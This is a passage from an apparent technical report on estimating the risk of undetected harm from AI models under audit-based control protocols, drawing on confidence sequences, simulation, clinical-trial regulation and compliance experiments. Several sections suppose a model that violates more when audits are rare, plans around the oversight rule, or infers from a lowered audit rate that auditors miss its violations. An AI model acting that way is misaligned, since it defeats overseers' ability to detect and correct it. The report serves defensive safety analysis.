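If the overseers find nothing, inverse-probability weighting gives an estimate of zero, because there are no finds to weight. A more useful number is the highest violation rate that could plausibly have produced a clean record. If the rate is p and audits are reliable, n independent audits all come back clean with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives approximately

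p = 3/n

If n audits find no failures, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is about 3/n, which is known as the rule of three. After 300 clean audits, the limit is 1%. The numerator depends on the confidence level. *SignalCount* (2026), which describes a service for counting rare items in large collections, uses 90%, which gives about 2.3/n. The 3.6% limit for the robot skill that completed 100 episodes corresponds to 97.5%, or about 3.7/n.

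*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) applies the rule to public tests of harmful AI output. If a model gives no harmful answers to 520 prompts, the upper limit on its rate of harmful answers is 0.57%. With 2,100 prompts, the largest test in the review, the limit is 0.14%. A model that gives harmful answers 0.1% of the time has a 73% chance of giving none in a 313-prompt test.

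Long deployments need far lower rates than this. Showing that p is below 1 in 100,000 takes 300,000 clean audits, three times the number of tasks in the example deployment, and even that rate is too high for the deployment to be safe. To keep the chance of a violation over 100,000 unaudited tasks below 5%, p would have to be about 1 in 2 million, and showing that would take nearly six million clean audits.

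The limit also depends on the conditions during the audits. If the overseers in the 1,000-task example had found nothing in their 300 audits, the 1% limit would hold only if the violation rate was the same in both halves. The 50 audits in the second half would, by themselves, give a limit of 5.8% for that half.

### Checking the record more than once

These limits are valid when the number of audits is chosen in advance. Overseers with an adaptive rule instead keep checking the results and act once the results are good enough. Waudby-Smith and colleagues describe the problem that arises when an analyst gets an inconclusive interval, collects more data, and computes a new one. The final sample size then depends on the data, so the usual guarantee no longer applies.

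Suppose the overseers recalculate the 95% upper limit on the failure rate after every audit and relax as soon as it falls below 1%. This takes 299 audits if they find no failures, 473 if they find one, and 628 if they find two. If the true rate is exactly 1%, the chance that they have wrongly relaxed is the intended 5% after 299 audits, but it rises to 7.6% by 473 audits and about 13% by 1,049. If they kept auditing indefinitely, they would be certain to relax eventually.

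Confidence sequences solve this problem. Howard, Ramdas and colleagues (2018), in *Time-uniform, nonparametric, nonasymptotic confidence sequences*, trace the idea to work by Darling and Robbins in 1967. *Confidence Horizons* (2026) explains that a 95% confidence sequence has a 95% chance that all its intervals, across every sample size, contain the true value, whereas ordinary 95% intervals each have that chance only individually. The overseers can therefore look at the results whenever they like, and stop or relax for any reason.

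Robbins found a simple version for failure rates, which *Implementing Monte Carlo Tests with P-value Buckets* (2017) sets out. After n audits with S finds, it keeps every rate p for which

(n + 1) × (probability of exactly S finds in n audits at rate p) > 0.05

To see why this works, imagine a gambler who starts with $1 and bets at fair odds against the claim that the rate is p. If the claim is true, the gambler's expected wealth stays at $1, so the chance that it ever reaches $20 is at most 1 in 20. The left side of the inequality is one divided by the wealth of a gambler who spreads the bets evenly over all possible rates. Once that wealth reaches $20, the method permanently rules out p.

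After a clean record S is zero, so the upper limit is the value of p that solves (n + 1)(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05. *Inference with Sequential Monte-Carlo Computation of p-values* (2024) uses the same equation for its upper limits. The results are:

| Clean audits | Limit for one planned look | Limit valid at every look |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.0% | 7.3% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 2.9% |
| 1,000 | 0.30% | 0.99% |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 0.12% |

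Overseers who want to relax once the limit falls below 1% now need 984 clean audits instead of 299. Howard and colleagues found that a well-tuned sequence for an ordinary average can stay within twice the usual width over a very wide range of sample sizes. The limits in the table are 2.5 to 4 times the usual ones. If the overseers can commit to looking only three times, they can allow a third of the 5% error at each look, which gives a limit of about 4.1/n, or 1.4% after 300 clean audits.

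The choice of confidence sequence matters a great deal for rare events. *Chance-Constrained Inference for Hallucination Risk Control in Large Language Models* (2026) samples answers from a language model until a confidence sequence shows that the rate of false statements is above or below a set limit. Its formula gives an interval of the same width whether errors are common or rare. After 300 answers with no false statements, the upper limit is about 9.9%, compared with 2.9% from Robbins's version.

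Other recent work deals with AI systems that keep changing. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) argues that ordinary guarantees are hard to justify once users adapt to a model's answers and developers update it. *Certified Adaptive Refresh* (2026) monitors a service that answers questions from a collection of documents, and tests whether every deployed version stays within its permitted error rate. The earlier such monitors it discusses cover only one fixed model. *Conformal Selective Acting* (2026) controls the error rate among released answers while training is still changing the model. Of the ten methods it compared, only its own kept the error rate within the limit throughout every test without refusing to answer. *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) uses confidence sequences to stop a test early and other models' past results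 to help choose the questions.

Confidence sequences can also test a new rule on old records. *Off-policy Confidence Sequences* (2021) constructs them for the value of a new rule, and Waudby-Smith and colleagues extend this to records from rules that adapted over time. Overseers could keep the old rule running, update the interval for the new rule's value after every task, and switch when they are confident the new rule is better. The tasks and their outcomes may drift over time, but they must not depend on the actions the old rule took.

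### Behaviour that would have been different

That last assumption fails if the model responds to oversight. Even the Yahoo test had a mild version of this problem. Visitors under the live rule often saw the same story repeatedly, which probably made them less likely to click on it, while visitors who got random stories rarely saw repeats. Li and colleagues dealt with this by counting repeated views as one, which worked because they knew the likely reaction and could remove it from the data.

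Adding more records doesn't fix the estimate if we don't know how the model reacts to a change in the audit rate. In the earlier adaptive example, the model committed violations more often at the low audit rate. If all the old records came from the high rate, replay would predict a 59% chance of undetected harm instead of the true 83%. A doubly robust estimator would be wrong for the same reason, and adding records would narrow a confidence sequence around the wrong violation rate.

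Weighting whole histories can in principle account for a model that reacts to the audits it has experienced. Dudík and colleagues note that medical researchers use it for this purpose, because an earlier treatment can change how a patient responds to a later one. But the weights become enormous again, so the method suits data with short histories from many separate patients. It also can't account for a reaction to the rule itself, for example if the model learns that audits are about to become rarer, because no old record contains that announcement.

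The 1,000-task example has the same ambiguity. The violation rate was 2% when the overseers audited half of the tasks and 10% when they audited a tenth. The tasks may have become riskier, or the model may have responded to the lighter auditing. The overall estimate of 6% is correct in both cases, but the two explanations imply different results had the overseers audited half of the tasks throughout. If the tasks became riskier, there would still have been about 60 violations, with about 30 undetected. If the model was responding to the audit rate, there would have been about 20, with about 10 undetected. The overseers can't tell from the records which explanation is right, because the audit rate changed only once and other things may have changed at the same time. If they had switched between the two rates at random many times, they could have compared the violation rates under each.

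## When a simple simulation is valid

Once developers know how often a model commits violations at each audit rate, they can simulate the whole deployment. A simple simulation uses random numbers to generate the tasks one at a time and applies the oversight rule to them as the overseers would. This works for almost any rule that developers can write as a program, but the accuracy of the estimate is limited by the accuracy of the probabilities used in the simulation.

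### The algorithm

A single run has five steps:

1. Set the protocol state to its starting value.
2. Draw at random whether the next task contains a violation.
3. Find the audit rate for the current protocol state. Draw whether the overseers audit the task and, if they do, whether the audit catches any violation.
4. Record any undetected harm and update the protocol state.
5. Return to step 2, unless the tasks have run out or the overseers have ended the deployment.

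The developer then repeats the run many times with new random numbers. The share of runs with at least one undetected harm is the estimated chance of harm, and one minus that share is the estimated deployment-level safety.

For example, take the earlier rule that audits half of all tasks, drops to 10% after two clean audits in a row, and goes back to 50% after a catch. A run might begin like this:

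| Task | Audit rate | Violation? | Audited? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | No | Yes | One clean audit |
| 2 | 50% | No | No | No change |
| 3 | 50% | No | Yes | Second clean audit, so the rate drops |
| 4 | 10% | No | No | No change |
| 5 | 10% | Yes | No | Undetected harm |

The exact recursion gave a 58.8% chance of undetected harm over 100 tasks under this rule. In 10,000 simulated runs, the share with undetected harm should usually be within one percentage point of that. Testing the program on a case with a known answer is a good way to find mistakes in it.

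A simple simulation can be valid even when oversight adapts to earlier results. As in off-policy evaluation, the probability of a history is a product of factors for each task. The simulation draws from the same factors in the same order, so it produces each history with the same probability as the deployment would. It draws only the violations independently, while its audits depend on earlier results, as they do in the deployment.

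For the invented deployment of 100,000 tasks, the simulation therefore gives the right answer, 13.5%, which the constant-risk formula missed badly.

Simulation can also handle rules with too many states for the recursion. Each run passes through only one sequence of states, so for a rule based on the last 100 audit results, the program needs to store only those 100 results.

### Getting the probabilities right

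The simulation is valid if every draw has the same probability as the real event would have, given everything that has happened so far. The violation draw most often fails this condition, because the model may respond to things that the oversight rule ignores.

Suppose the overseers audit a random 10% of tasks throughout, and the model commits violations on 0.1% of tasks normally but on 2% whenever its last 20 tasks have all gone unaudited. The audits don't depend on past tasks, so there is no protocol state to track, but the simulation still needs to count the tasks since the last audit because that count affects the model's behaviour. The developer also needs test runs long enough to show the higher rate. Runs of 20 tasks would show only the 0.1% rate, and a 500-task simulation using that rate would give a 36% chance of undetected harm, when the true chance is about 74%. The simulated state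 must also include anything else that affects the model's behaviour, such as notes it keeps between sessions.

Developers also need to measure outcomes at every level of oversight that the rule can reach, much like the coverage condition for audit records. Under the adaptive rule in the table, a deployment runs only about four tasks at the 50% rate before the rule relaxes oversight. Those tasks contribute only about two percentage points of the 58.8% chance of harm, so a developer who ran all the tests at 50% would miss the conditions that produce most of the risk. If the rule can also lower the rate to 1%, a developer who has tested only at 50% and 10% has to extrapolate how the model behaves at 1%.

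The simulation also assumes the overseers follow the rule. In the invented deployment, they are supposed to keep auditing everything if they find a violation in the first thousand tasks. If they relax the auditing anyway in one out of five such cases, perhaps because audits are expensive and the violation looked minor, the chance of undetected harm rises from 13.5% to about 31%. A developer could add these lapses to the simulation, but would need to know how common they are.

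Cautious departures from the rule are less of a problem. If overseers sometimes add audits that the rule doesn't require, the simulated risk is still an upper limit on the real risk, as long as the model doesn't react to the extra audits and clean results from them don't count towards relaxing oversight. If those results did count, the overseers could relax sooner.

None of this covers a model that plans around the rule, because the developer cannot measure a plan the model has had no reason to carry out yet. The worst case from backward induction is more useful for such a model.

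### Causes shared by a whole run

Independent draws give wrong estimates when many tasks share a cause of failure. Suppose 10% of systems commit violations on 1% of tasks and the rest never do, so the average violation rate is 0.1%. A simulation that draws 1,000 tasks independently at this rate gives a 63% chance of at least one violation (1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰).

A correct simulation draws the type of system once, at the start of each run, and keeps it for all 1,000 tasks. Then 90% of runs have no violations. The other 10% average about ten violations each and almost always have at least one, so the chance of any violation is about 10%.

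| | Independent draws at the average rate | One type of system per run |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of violations | 1 | 1 |
| Chance of at least one | 63% | 10% |
| Chance of five or more | 0.4% | 9.7% |

The independent simulation greatly overestimates the chance of at least some harm and greatly underestimates the chance of a large amount of harm. It gets the average number of violations right, but only until the oversight adapts. For example, if the overseers audit 10% of the tasks and end the deployment at the first catch, independent draws give an average of 0.86 undetected violations, but the true average is 0.57. In reality, the violations all come from a few bad systems, and the overseers catch most of these systems before the 1,000 tasks are over. The independent simulation spreads the same violations thinly over all the runs, so the overseers rarely catch anything and shutdowns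 prevent far fewer violations.

Independent draws can also make a protocol look much safer than it is. Suppose tests show that audits catch half of all violations. If each audit is an independent coin flip and a system commits ten violations on audited tasks, the chance that all ten go undetected is about 0.1%. But the audits may catch every violation by half of the systems and none by the other half, because some systems use a trick that the auditors don't recognise. The overall catch rate is still 50%, but the chance that all ten go undetected is now 50%.

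The simulation should generally draw each cause as often as it changes in the deployment. It should draw the type of system once per run, and the mix of tasks once a month if customers' projects change monthly. Agents tend to make more errors after a first one, so it may be better to draw whole recorded sessions than single tasks.

An unknown violation rate is also a shared cause. As with the recursion, the developer can simulate each possible rate separately and then average the results, which also shows the result for each rate. In the example, the 10% is an average of zero for good systems and nearly 100% for bad ones, and no individual system has a 10% chance of a violation. The developer has to estimate the share of bad systems from evidence outside the simulation, but pooled test results would show only the average violation rate of 0.1%.

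### How many runs are enough

A deployment that is safe enough to approve should have a small chance of undetected harm, so few of the simulated runs will contain any. If the chance is p, then N runs contain Np harmful ones on average, with a standard deviation of about √(Np) when p is small. The relative error e, which is the standard error divided by p, is therefore about 1/√(Np). Solving for N gives

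N ≈ 1/(p e²)

Reducing the error to 10% takes about 100 harmful runs, which means 10,000 runs in total if p is 1 in 100, or a million if p is 1 in 10,000. With 100,000 tasks per run, a million runs require 100 billion simulated tasks, which would take nearly three hours on a computer that simulates ten million tasks a second.

More runs do not correct errors in the inputs. If the violation rate comes from a test that found ten violations, it has a relative error of about 32%. When p is small, it is often roughly proportional to the violation rate, so p will also have a relative error of about 32%, regardless of the number of runs.

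The problem is worse when the test found no violations. A simulation that draws its tasks from 300 clean test results will never produce a violation, so it will put the chance of one at zero, with no visible uncertainty. But the 95% upper limit on the violation rate after 300 clean tests is 1%, and at that rate 100 unaudited tasks have a 63% chance of at least one violation. The test is therefore compatible with any chance from zero to 63%.

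### Simulating rare harm

Importance sampling reduces the number of runs by making harm artificially common in the simulation and then correcting the estimate. For example, a deployment might have 1,000 tasks, each with a 1 in 10 million chance of a violation, and overseers who audit half of the tasks throughout. The chance of undetected harm is then about 1 in 20,000, so an ordinary simulation needs about two million runs to estimate it with a 10% error.

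Now suppose the developer simulates a violation rate of 1 in 1,000 instead. About 37% of runs contain exactly one violation, and the overseers miss it in half of those. To correct for the inflated rate, each run gets a weight, which is the probability of its draws at the true rate v divided by their probability at the inflated rate v′. With one violation in n tasks, the weight is

(v/v′) × [(1 − v)/(1 − v′)]ⁿ⁻¹

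which comes to 0.0001 × 2.72, or 0.000272. Multiplying this by the 18.4% of runs with one missed violation gives 0.00005, or 1 in 20,000, as it should. Runs with several violations have such small weights that they hardly affect the total. About 450 runs are enough for a 10% error. The audit probabilities do not appear in the weight because the simulation leaves them unchanged, so the same correction works for an adaptive rule.

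This resembles weighting old audit records, except that the developer can choose which probabilities to change. A bad choice can be hard to notice. If the developer raised the violation rate only for the first 500 tasks, violations in the second half would still be extremely rare, and 450 runs would almost certainly contain none. The estimate would be near 1 in 40,000, half the true value, but it would look precise. Under an adaptive rule, a developer who doesn't yet know when most of the harm happens could easily make this mistake.

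Splitting is useful when harm requires several unlikely steps in sequence. For example, overseers might have to relax three times before a violation can get through. The developer runs the simulation until some runs reach the first step, makes many copies of those runs, and continues each copy with new random numbers until some reach the next step. The developer then estimates the chance of harm by multiplying together the fraction of runs that reached each step.

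If there are four steps, each with a probability of 1 in 10, the overall chance is 1 in 10,000. Estimating it with a 10% error then takes about 3,600 partial runs per step, or 14,400 in total, instead of a million full runs. This figure assumes that the runs reaching each step are about equally likely to complete the remaining steps. Every copy must also keep the full simulated state, including the type of system. If the copies drew a new type, the simulation would again treat a shared cause as independent. Splitting helps little if a single unlikely event on one task causes the harm, because there are no intermediate steps at which to make copies.

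### Adaptive clinical trials

Drug regulators already review simulations of this kind. In an adaptive clinical trial, researchers look at the results partway through and may stop early, drop a treatment, or change how many patients receive each one. *Designing and evaluating advanced adaptive randomised clinical trials* (Granholm, Jensen and colleagues, 2025) explains that simple formulas cannot predict how the more complex designs will perform, so researchers have to simulate them.

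The main example compares three treatments. The first analysis takes place when results are in for 500 patients, and another follows after every 250 more, up to 10,000, for a maximum of 39 analyses. In one scenario, all three treatments have the same 25% risk of a bad outcome, so declaring any of them superior is a mistake. The false positive rate is the share of simulated trials in which this happens.

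The example also includes a delay, since at most of the analyses 200 patients have joined the trial but don't have results yet. Audits take time too. If each audit takes as long as 200 further tasks, a system that violates on 1% of tasks will commit two more violations on average between the task that reveals the problem and the end of that task's audit. A simulation with instant audit results would leave out these violations.

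The main international guidance on reviewing such trials is a draft from the International Council for Harmonisation (ICH), in which drug regulators and companies agree on common standards. ICH endorsed the draft in June 2025, and the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) released it for comment as *E20 Adaptive Designs for Clinical Trials* (2025). ICH apparently had not made it final by late 2026. *ICH adopts GCP Annex 2, announces progress on other guidelines* (Eglovitch, 2026) does not list it among the guidelines adopted or progressing after ICH's June meeting. In November, ICH announced the adoption of a guideline on stability testing, according to RAPS's *Final ICH Q1 stability testing guideline expected to be released soon*.

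#### Rules fixed in advance

Under E20, researchers should specify the number and timing of the interim analyses, and the rule they expect to follow at each one, before the trial begins. Their statistical method determines how strictly they must then follow the rule. Some methods stay valid if researchers depart from it, for example because the more effective of two doses turns out to have an unexpected side effect. Other methods are valid only if researchers follow the rule exactly, and researchers must then state this in the trial plan. In its draft, FDA generally prefers the flexible methods.

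EFPIA, a European federation of drug companies, objected to this preference in its comments on the European Medicines Agency's draft, which appear in EMA's *Overview of comments received* (2026). EFPIA argued that if a method allows for departures, researchers usually need stronger evidence before they can declare a drug effective, so the trial has to be larger or has a lower chance of success. It wanted researchers to quantify and compare the two risks for each trial. It also pointed out that researchers cannot simulate departures for safety reasons in advance, since nobody knows what the safety problem will be.

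AI overseers face the same choice. They can commit to a rule and rely on the simulation. Or they can stay free to use their judgement and rely on a bound that holds whatever they decide, such as the worst case at the lowest audit rate allowed. Overseers will probably want to override the rule when something strange happens, so depending on the simulation alone would be unwise.

#### Biased estimates

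A trial that stops early when results look good will overstate the treatment's effect on average, because lucky results make it more likely to stop. Choosing the best of several treatments halfway through has a similar effect. In its draft, the FDA warns that if researchers change the size of a trial because of its early results and then analyse it in the usual way, the false positive rate can more than double. The FDA asks researchers to estimate the bias, by simulation if necessary, and to use adjusted estimates where these exist.

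The bias can be large for audits. Suppose a model commits violations on 1% of tasks, and the overseers relax oversight if 300 audits find no more than one violation. This happens in about 20% of deployments, and in those the audits find violations on only 0.25% of audited tasks on average. If the developer puts that figure into a new simulation of the remaining tasks, the simulation will predict only a quarter of the undetected violations that actually occur. Estimating the rate only from audits run after the decision would avoid this bias, but it takes more audits. The developer could instead simulate the whole procedure from the start under several fixed violation rates, which would include the deployments that pass the audits by luck.

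#### Behaviour that changes with the design

E20 also warns that knowing the interim results, or even knowing that a trial has changed, can affect people's behaviour "in ways that are difficult to predict and impossible to adjust for". If doctors and patients hear that a drug is doing badly, fewer may join the trial and more may drop out. They may also work out the results from the change itself. If the researchers enlarge the trial by an amount that depends on the drug's apparent effect, anyone who knows the formula and the new size can calculate that effect.

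EFPIA gave an even simpler case, in which half of the patients get the drug at first and two thirds get it later. If the average outcome is D with the drug and P with a placebo, the average over all patients moves from (D + P)/2 to (2D + P)/3, a change of (D − P)/6. Multiplying the change by six gives the drug's effect, even without knowing which patients received the drug.

An AI model that knew the oversight rule could learn from a change in the same way. If the audit rate dropped, the model could infer that the recent audits had come back clean, perhaps including one of a task on which it had committed a violation. It would then know that the auditors miss this kind of violation. A simulation based on tests of a model without that knowledge would use the wrong violation rate from then on.

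The FDA's draft suggests keeping the details of the rule in a confidential document and using only a few possible adjustments, so that each one reveals little. Using only a few adjustments would work for AI oversight too, but keeping the rule secret may be harder if the model can observe how often the overseers check its work.

The draft also asks researchers to consider any differences between the results before and after a change. Detecting a difference takes a lot of data when violations are rare. If a model's violation rate doubled from 1% to 2% when the overseers relaxed, researchers would need about 2,300 audits from each period to have an 80% chance of detecting the increase. At a 10% audit rate, the second period would have to last about 23,000 tasks.

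#### What regulators want to see

Researchers who rely on simulations have to submit a report on them before the trial starts. Under E20, the report covers the questions, the designs compared, the assumptions and the evidence for them, the number of runs, and any custom code. It also includes examples of individual simulated trials and lists the limits on interpreting the results. One of the designs should be a benchmark whose behaviour is well understood. A report on an AI control protocol could use a constant audit rate as the benchmark, since the exact answer is easy to calculate.

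Eglovitch (2026), in *EU pharmaceutical groups suggest fixes to ICH E20 guideline*, reported that companies complained about the workload because they felt they had to justify adaptive designs far more than ordinary ones. The complaint is reasonable for standard designs with known formulas. It is less convincing for new kinds of rules, which include most rules for overseeing AI systems.

### Whether simulation can prove that errors are under control

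Clinical trials typically aim for at most a 2.5% chance of concluding that an ineffective drug works. The FDA's *Adaptive Designs for Clinical Trials of Drugs and Biologics* (2019) defines this chance as the maximum over all the scenarios in which the drug does not work. There are many such scenarios, which differ in how well patients on the placebo do and how much their outcomes vary.

For a single scenario, simulation can measure the error rate very accurately. E20 suggests that 100,000 or more runs per scenario may be necessary. At a true error rate of 2.5%, 100,000 runs give a standard error of about 0.05 percentage points. But the draft notes that nobody can simulate every scenario, even for the simplest trial, so a design whose error control depends on simulation carries extra uncertainty and needs extra justification. Researchers have to show that their scenarios cover the plausible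 range and are close enough together. One way is to prove that the error rate only rises or only falls as an assumption changes, so the worst case is at one end of the range.

Many trial designers are more comfortable with simulation. Granholm and colleagues treat it as the normal way to check error rates in advanced designs. In comments published by EMA, EFPIA defended trials that shift patients towards the better treatment, arguing in part that researchers check the error rate by simulation beforehand. E20 suggests instead that these trials adjust the allocation only once or a few times and combine the stages with weights chosen in advance. This can be shown mathematically to control the error rate in every scenario. EFPIA replied that such methods can be inefficient, because researchers have to choose the weights before they know how the trial will go.

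The invented deployment of 100,000 tasks shows why the gaps between scenarios matter:

| Violation rate | Chance of undetected harm |
|---|---|
| 1 in 500 | 13.5% |
| 1 in 5,000 | 82% |
| 1 in 12,600 | 91% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 39% |
| 1 in a million | 5% |

A developer who simulated only the highest and lowest of these rates would report a maximum risk of 13.5%. The true maximum is about 91%, at a rate of roughly 1 in 12,600.

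With one unknown rate, a fine grid solves the problem with little compute. Six unknowns with ten values each make a million scenarios, and simulating each one 100,000 times would take 100 billion runs. The assumptions about an untrusted model are also harder to limit than those about patients. Earlier trials usually show roughly how patients on a placebo will do, but there may be no data on what a model does when it believes the overseers have stopped checking.

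E20's caution therefore seems right for AI oversight. One bad scenario in a simulation is enough to show that a protocol may be unsafe, but a set of good ones doesn't put an upper bound on the risk without an argument about the scenarios in between. Backward induction provides that argument for every behaviour on its list, including those nobody thought to simulate, though its bound may be too high to justify a deployment that is actually safe.

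## Laboratory experiments on audits that depend on past behaviour

To simulate a deployment, developers need to know how behaviour responds to oversight. Backward induction doesn't require this knowledge because it assumes the worst response. Economists have measured actual responses in laboratory experiments, mostly with students who play taxpayers or polluting firms for small amounts of money. The experimenter sees every violation, including those that no audit catches. The experimenter also decides who faces which audit rule, so if people behave differently under two rules, the rules are probably the cause.

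### Harrington's two inspection groups

Several of these experiments test a model that the economist Winston Harrington published in 1988. He wanted to explain why US firms seemed to comply with pollution rules most of the time, even though regulators rarely punished known violations and fines were small compared with the cost of complying. Heyes (2000), in *Implementing Environmental Regulation*, gives Harrington's figures for Connecticut, where regulators knew of about 800 violations in an average year but imposed penalties, averaging $221, in only 21 cases.

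In the model, the regulator puts firms into a lightly inspected group and a heavily inspected group with larger fines. Firms move between them as follows:

- A firm in the light group moves to the heavy group if inspectors catch it in violation.
- A firm in the heavy group returns to the light group with probability u if inspectors find it complying.
- In all other cases, the firm stays where it is.

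Cason and Gangadharan (2006), in *An Experimental Study of Compliance and Leverage in Auditing and Regulatory Enforcement*, tested the model with an inspection rate of 20% and a fine of 50 in the light group, and 50% and 300 in the heavy group. Suppose complying costs a firm 200 per period, and the firm values each period at 90% of the one before. The expected fine for a violation is 10 in the light group and 150 in the heavy group, both less than the cost of complying, so a firm that considered only the current period would violate in both.

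Now suppose u is 0.9. A firm that complies in the heavy group has a 45% chance of returning to the light group, where violating costs less. If it plans optimally, its total discounted future costs are about 599 starting in the light group and 877 starting in the heavy group. Complying costs 50 more than violating in the current period, but the chance of returning to the light group is worth 0.9 × 0.45 × (877 − 599), or about 112. The firm therefore complies in the heavy group even though the expected fine is less than the cost of complying, an effect economists call leverage. Leverage raises the highest cost at which a firm will comply in the heavy group from 150 to about 350.

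The threat of being moved to the heavy group doesn't increase compliance in the light group, at least for a firm that calculates perfectly. After a move, the firm can comply at 200 per period, the same as it would have paid by complying all along. It therefore complies in the light group only if the cost is below 10, just as it would if the heavy group didn't exist.

A firm with a cost of 200 spends 69% of its time in the light group, where it always violates, and 31% in the heavy group, where it always complies. Inspectors visit it in about 29% of periods. If they spread those visits evenly and always fined violations 300, the expected fine would be 88 and the firm would never comply. Harrington's rule is clearly better for a regulator who wants to reduce average pollution. It is much less useful for deployment-level safety, because a system that behaved like this firm would violate on its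 first task under light oversight, with an 80% chance of escaping detection.

The best value of u depends on the firm's compliance cost. If u falls to 0.1, a firm with a cost of 200 stops trying to return and always violates. A firm with a cost of 100 still complies in the heavy group, but it spends 80% of its time there instead of 31%. Raymond (1999) found in *Enforcement leverage when penalties are restricted* that Harrington's results depend heavily on assuming that all firms are identical and that their compliance costs are known. Overseers of an AI system don't even know whether it loses anything by complying.

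Another version of the model adds a third group for habitual offenders, from which no firm ever returns. This can greatly reduce violations, but Cason and Gangadharan point out that if inspectors sometimes mistake compliance for a violation, every firm eventually ends up in the third group and inspectors have to visit all of them in every period. An AI control protocol that permanently audits everything after repeated catches would have the same problem if some of the catches were false alarms.

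### Targeting compared with random auditing

*The Good, the Bad, and the Regulator* (Clark, Friesen and Muller, 2004) compared Harrington's rule with random auditing and with optimal targeting, which Friesen designed to reach a given rate of compliance with as few inspections as possible. Under optimal targeting, inspectors never visit the first group. They move people from it to the second group with a fixed probability, regardless of their past behaviour.

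Random auditing produced the most compliance, and optimal targeting needed the fewest inspections. Harrington's rule was in between. Cason and Gangadharan report that participants under that rule complied 12% of the time in the light group and 75% of the time in the heavy group, whereas participants who calculated perfectly would have complied 0% and 100% of the time. They also note that the rule did well on compliance per inspection. Clark and colleagues tested only one compliance cost and one set of parameters for each rule, so the ranking might differ under other conditions.

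Overseers who wanted the protocol with the fewest audits would favour Friesen's rule. But if a model could tell that it was in the unaudited group, it could commit violations there with no risk of detection, and the audit records would not cover its behaviour in that group.

Compliance also depends on which periods auditors check after they catch someone. In a tax experiment by Alm, Cronshaw and McKee, which Cason and Gangadharan describe, being caught could lead to guaranteed audits of either future or earlier periods. Compliance was lower when the extra audits covered future periods, because people could cheat until they were caught and then report honestly for the next two periods. Reporting honestly after being caught didn't protect them from audits of earlier periods. Pollution regulators usually can't measure last year's emissions, but overseers of an AI system can check its earlier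 work if they keep full logs.

### Gradual responses to incentives

Cason and Gangadharan recruited 114 undergraduates at Purdue University, each of whom made 61 choices between complying and violating. The choices came in seven sequences with different compliance costs and chances of return. Each sequence had a 90% chance of continuing after each period, which gave participants a reason to discount the future by 10% per period, as in the model.

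In the light group, participants violated 73% to 93% of the time in the six conditions where the model predicted 100%. In a seventh condition, where complying cost only 7 and the model predicted no violations, they violated 17% of the time. The table shows how often they violated in the heavy group:

| Cost of complying | Chance of return (u) | Perfect calculation | Observed | Noisy choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
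| 100 | 90% | 0% | 18% | 18% |
| 100 | 10% | 0% | 22% | 22% |
| 200 | 90% | 0% | 37% | 29% |
| 200 | 10% | 100% | 49% | 42% |
| 375 | 90% | 100% | 64% | 50% |
| 375 | 10% | 100% | 81% | 79% |

The violation rate rose as complying became more expensive or the chance of return fell, but it never jumped from 0% to 100%. Every participant violated at least a third of the time and complied at least 15% of the time, so they didn't divide neatly into honest and dishonest people.

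The last column uses a model of bounded rationality, in which people make mistakes but are less likely to make expensive ones. Each person chooses between three plans: always comply, comply only in the heavy group, or never comply. If plan i has an expected payoff of Uᵢ, the chance of choosing it is

exp(Uᵢ/μ) / Σⱼ exp(Uⱼ/μ)

where the sum runs over all three plans. The parameter μ measures how noisy the choices are. When it is close to zero, people nearly always choose the best plan, and when it is very large, they choose almost at random. Cason and Gangadharan estimated a single value of 976 for all six conditions. In the second row of the table, for example, the expected payoffs are 3,000 for always complying, 3,125 for complying only in the heavy group and 2,500 for never complying. The formula gives the last plan a probability of 22%, which is also how often participants violated.

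The noisy model's predictions are off by at most 14 percentage points, while predictions that assume perfect calculation are off by 18 to 51. The noisy model does this with only one adjustable number, so it is a convincing description of these choices. Adding risk aversion didn't improve the fit. People got better with practice, and the estimate of μ fell from 1,144 in the first four sequences to 747 in the last three.

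The third row is the most worrying for a forecast. A developer who assumed perfect calculation would predict no violations under heavy inspection, but participants violated 37% of the time. With half of the violations escaping inspection, ten independent periods at that rate would have an 87% chance of at least one undetected violation. In the next row, the same assumption is too pessimistic. The developer would predict constant violations, but participants violated about half of the time.

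The present audit rate isn't enough to forecast violations either. Both rows had an audit rate of 50%, a fine of 300 and a compliance cost of 200. Only the chance of a future return to light inspection differed, and it changed the violation rate from 37% to 49%. A developer testing an AI model at a fixed audit rate could miss this kind of effect if the model has information about how good behaviour will be rewarded in the real deployment.

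Noisy choice is also a problem for rules that deter violations with the fewest possible audits. Under Harrington's optimal settings, a firm in the heavy group only just prefers to comply, so Cason and Gangadharan's model predicts that it would comply only about half of the time. In the inspection games, announcing odds slightly above the point of indifference was enough to deter an opponent who calculated perfectly, but the inspector would need a much larger margin with human opponents.

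### Lasting effects of earlier enforcement

In Harrington's model, a firm's history matters only because it determines which group the firm is in now. Bruttel and Friehe (2010), in *On the path dependence of tax compliance*, tested whether earlier enforcement still affects people once everyone faces the same rules. Their 224 participants, students at the University of Konstanz, earned income by finding numbers in a grid, then decided how much of it to declare for a 30% tax. Audits were random, and anyone caught evading had to pay a multiple of the evaded tax.

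There were 20 rounds. Depending on the treatment, the audit rate was 10% or 20% and the fine was four or eight times the evaded tax. Some participants kept the same rules throughout, while others had a change in either the audit rate or the fine after round 10. In every treatment, declaring nothing gave the highest expected income. The table compares average declarations in the last ten rounds:

| Change after round 10 | Declared by people who had the change | Declared by people who always had the new rule |
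|---|---|---|
| Fine goes from 4 to 8 times the tax | 32% | 47% |
| Fine goes from 8 to 4 times the tax | 34% | 21% |
| Audit rate goes from 10% to 20% | 32% | 41% |
| Audit rate goes from 20% to 10% | 22% | 21% |

People who had faced a low fine declared less under the high fine than people who had always faced the high fine. People who had started with a high fine declared more under the low fine than people who had always faced the low fine. Both differences are only weakly significant (p between 0.05 and 0.1). For the audit rate, neither comparison is significant on its own. However, in a regression that controlled for income, attitudes to risk and other differences, Bruttel and Friehe found that a high audit rate in the past raised declared income by about a third as much as a high audit rate in the present.

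The evidence is therefore reasonable for fines and fairly weak for audit rates. Each treatment had only 30 to 34 people, and chance differences between the groups were large. In the first ten rounds, for instance, two groups faced the same rules but declared 23% and 16% of their income. The group that declared 16% is in the first row of the table, so some of its later gap may have been there from the start.

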